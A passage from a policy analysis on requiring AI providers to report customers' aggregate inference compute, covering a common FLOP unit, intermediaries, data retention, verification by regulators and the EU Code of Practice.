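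Snowflake lets administrators raise an employee's limit until a set date. A provider could do the same for a verified researcher with a large project, so that anyone who took over the account after that date wouldn't get the higher limit.

### What a reporting duty would need

Providers wouldn't need much new software to report heavy users, but a law would have to set a common unit, such as FLOP calculated from itemised token counts, and require providers to add up usage across the accounts they can link to one customer. Rate limits and budgets don't produce this total, because they apply to an account, an employee or a group that an administrator has chosen.

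The law would also have to specify who reports when a request passes through an intermediary. The AI Act and the state laws regulate companies that develop models, so a duty based on them could leave out a coding-assistant company that has no model of its own, along with its heavy users. Employers that set budgets know which employee reached a limit, but requiring them to report their own staff to a government would be much more intrusive than requiring the company that sells the service to report.

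Providers would have to keep monthly totals long enough for investigators to use them. They wouldn't need to keep prompts and answers, so a law could require them to keep totals for a year without extending the 30-day retention period for content. The law could also require providers to delete the records of customers who never came near the threshold.

The regulator would need a way to check the reports, since a provider has little reason to draw attention to the customers who bring in most of its revenue. A large customer might move to a competitor if a report could expose its plans, so a provider that reported strictly on its own could lose business without making heavy use any more visible. A legal duty on all large providers would remove much of this disadvantage, though customers could still move to providers abroad or run open models themselves.

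The EU's Code of Practice is probably the quickest way to try such reports, because it already calls for a benchmark of inference compute and the Commission can update it without amending the AI Act. Developers could add the number of accounts in each band of use, without naming the account holders. A duty to identify individual customers would probably need new legislation, because the Code can only help developers meet the Act's existing duties.
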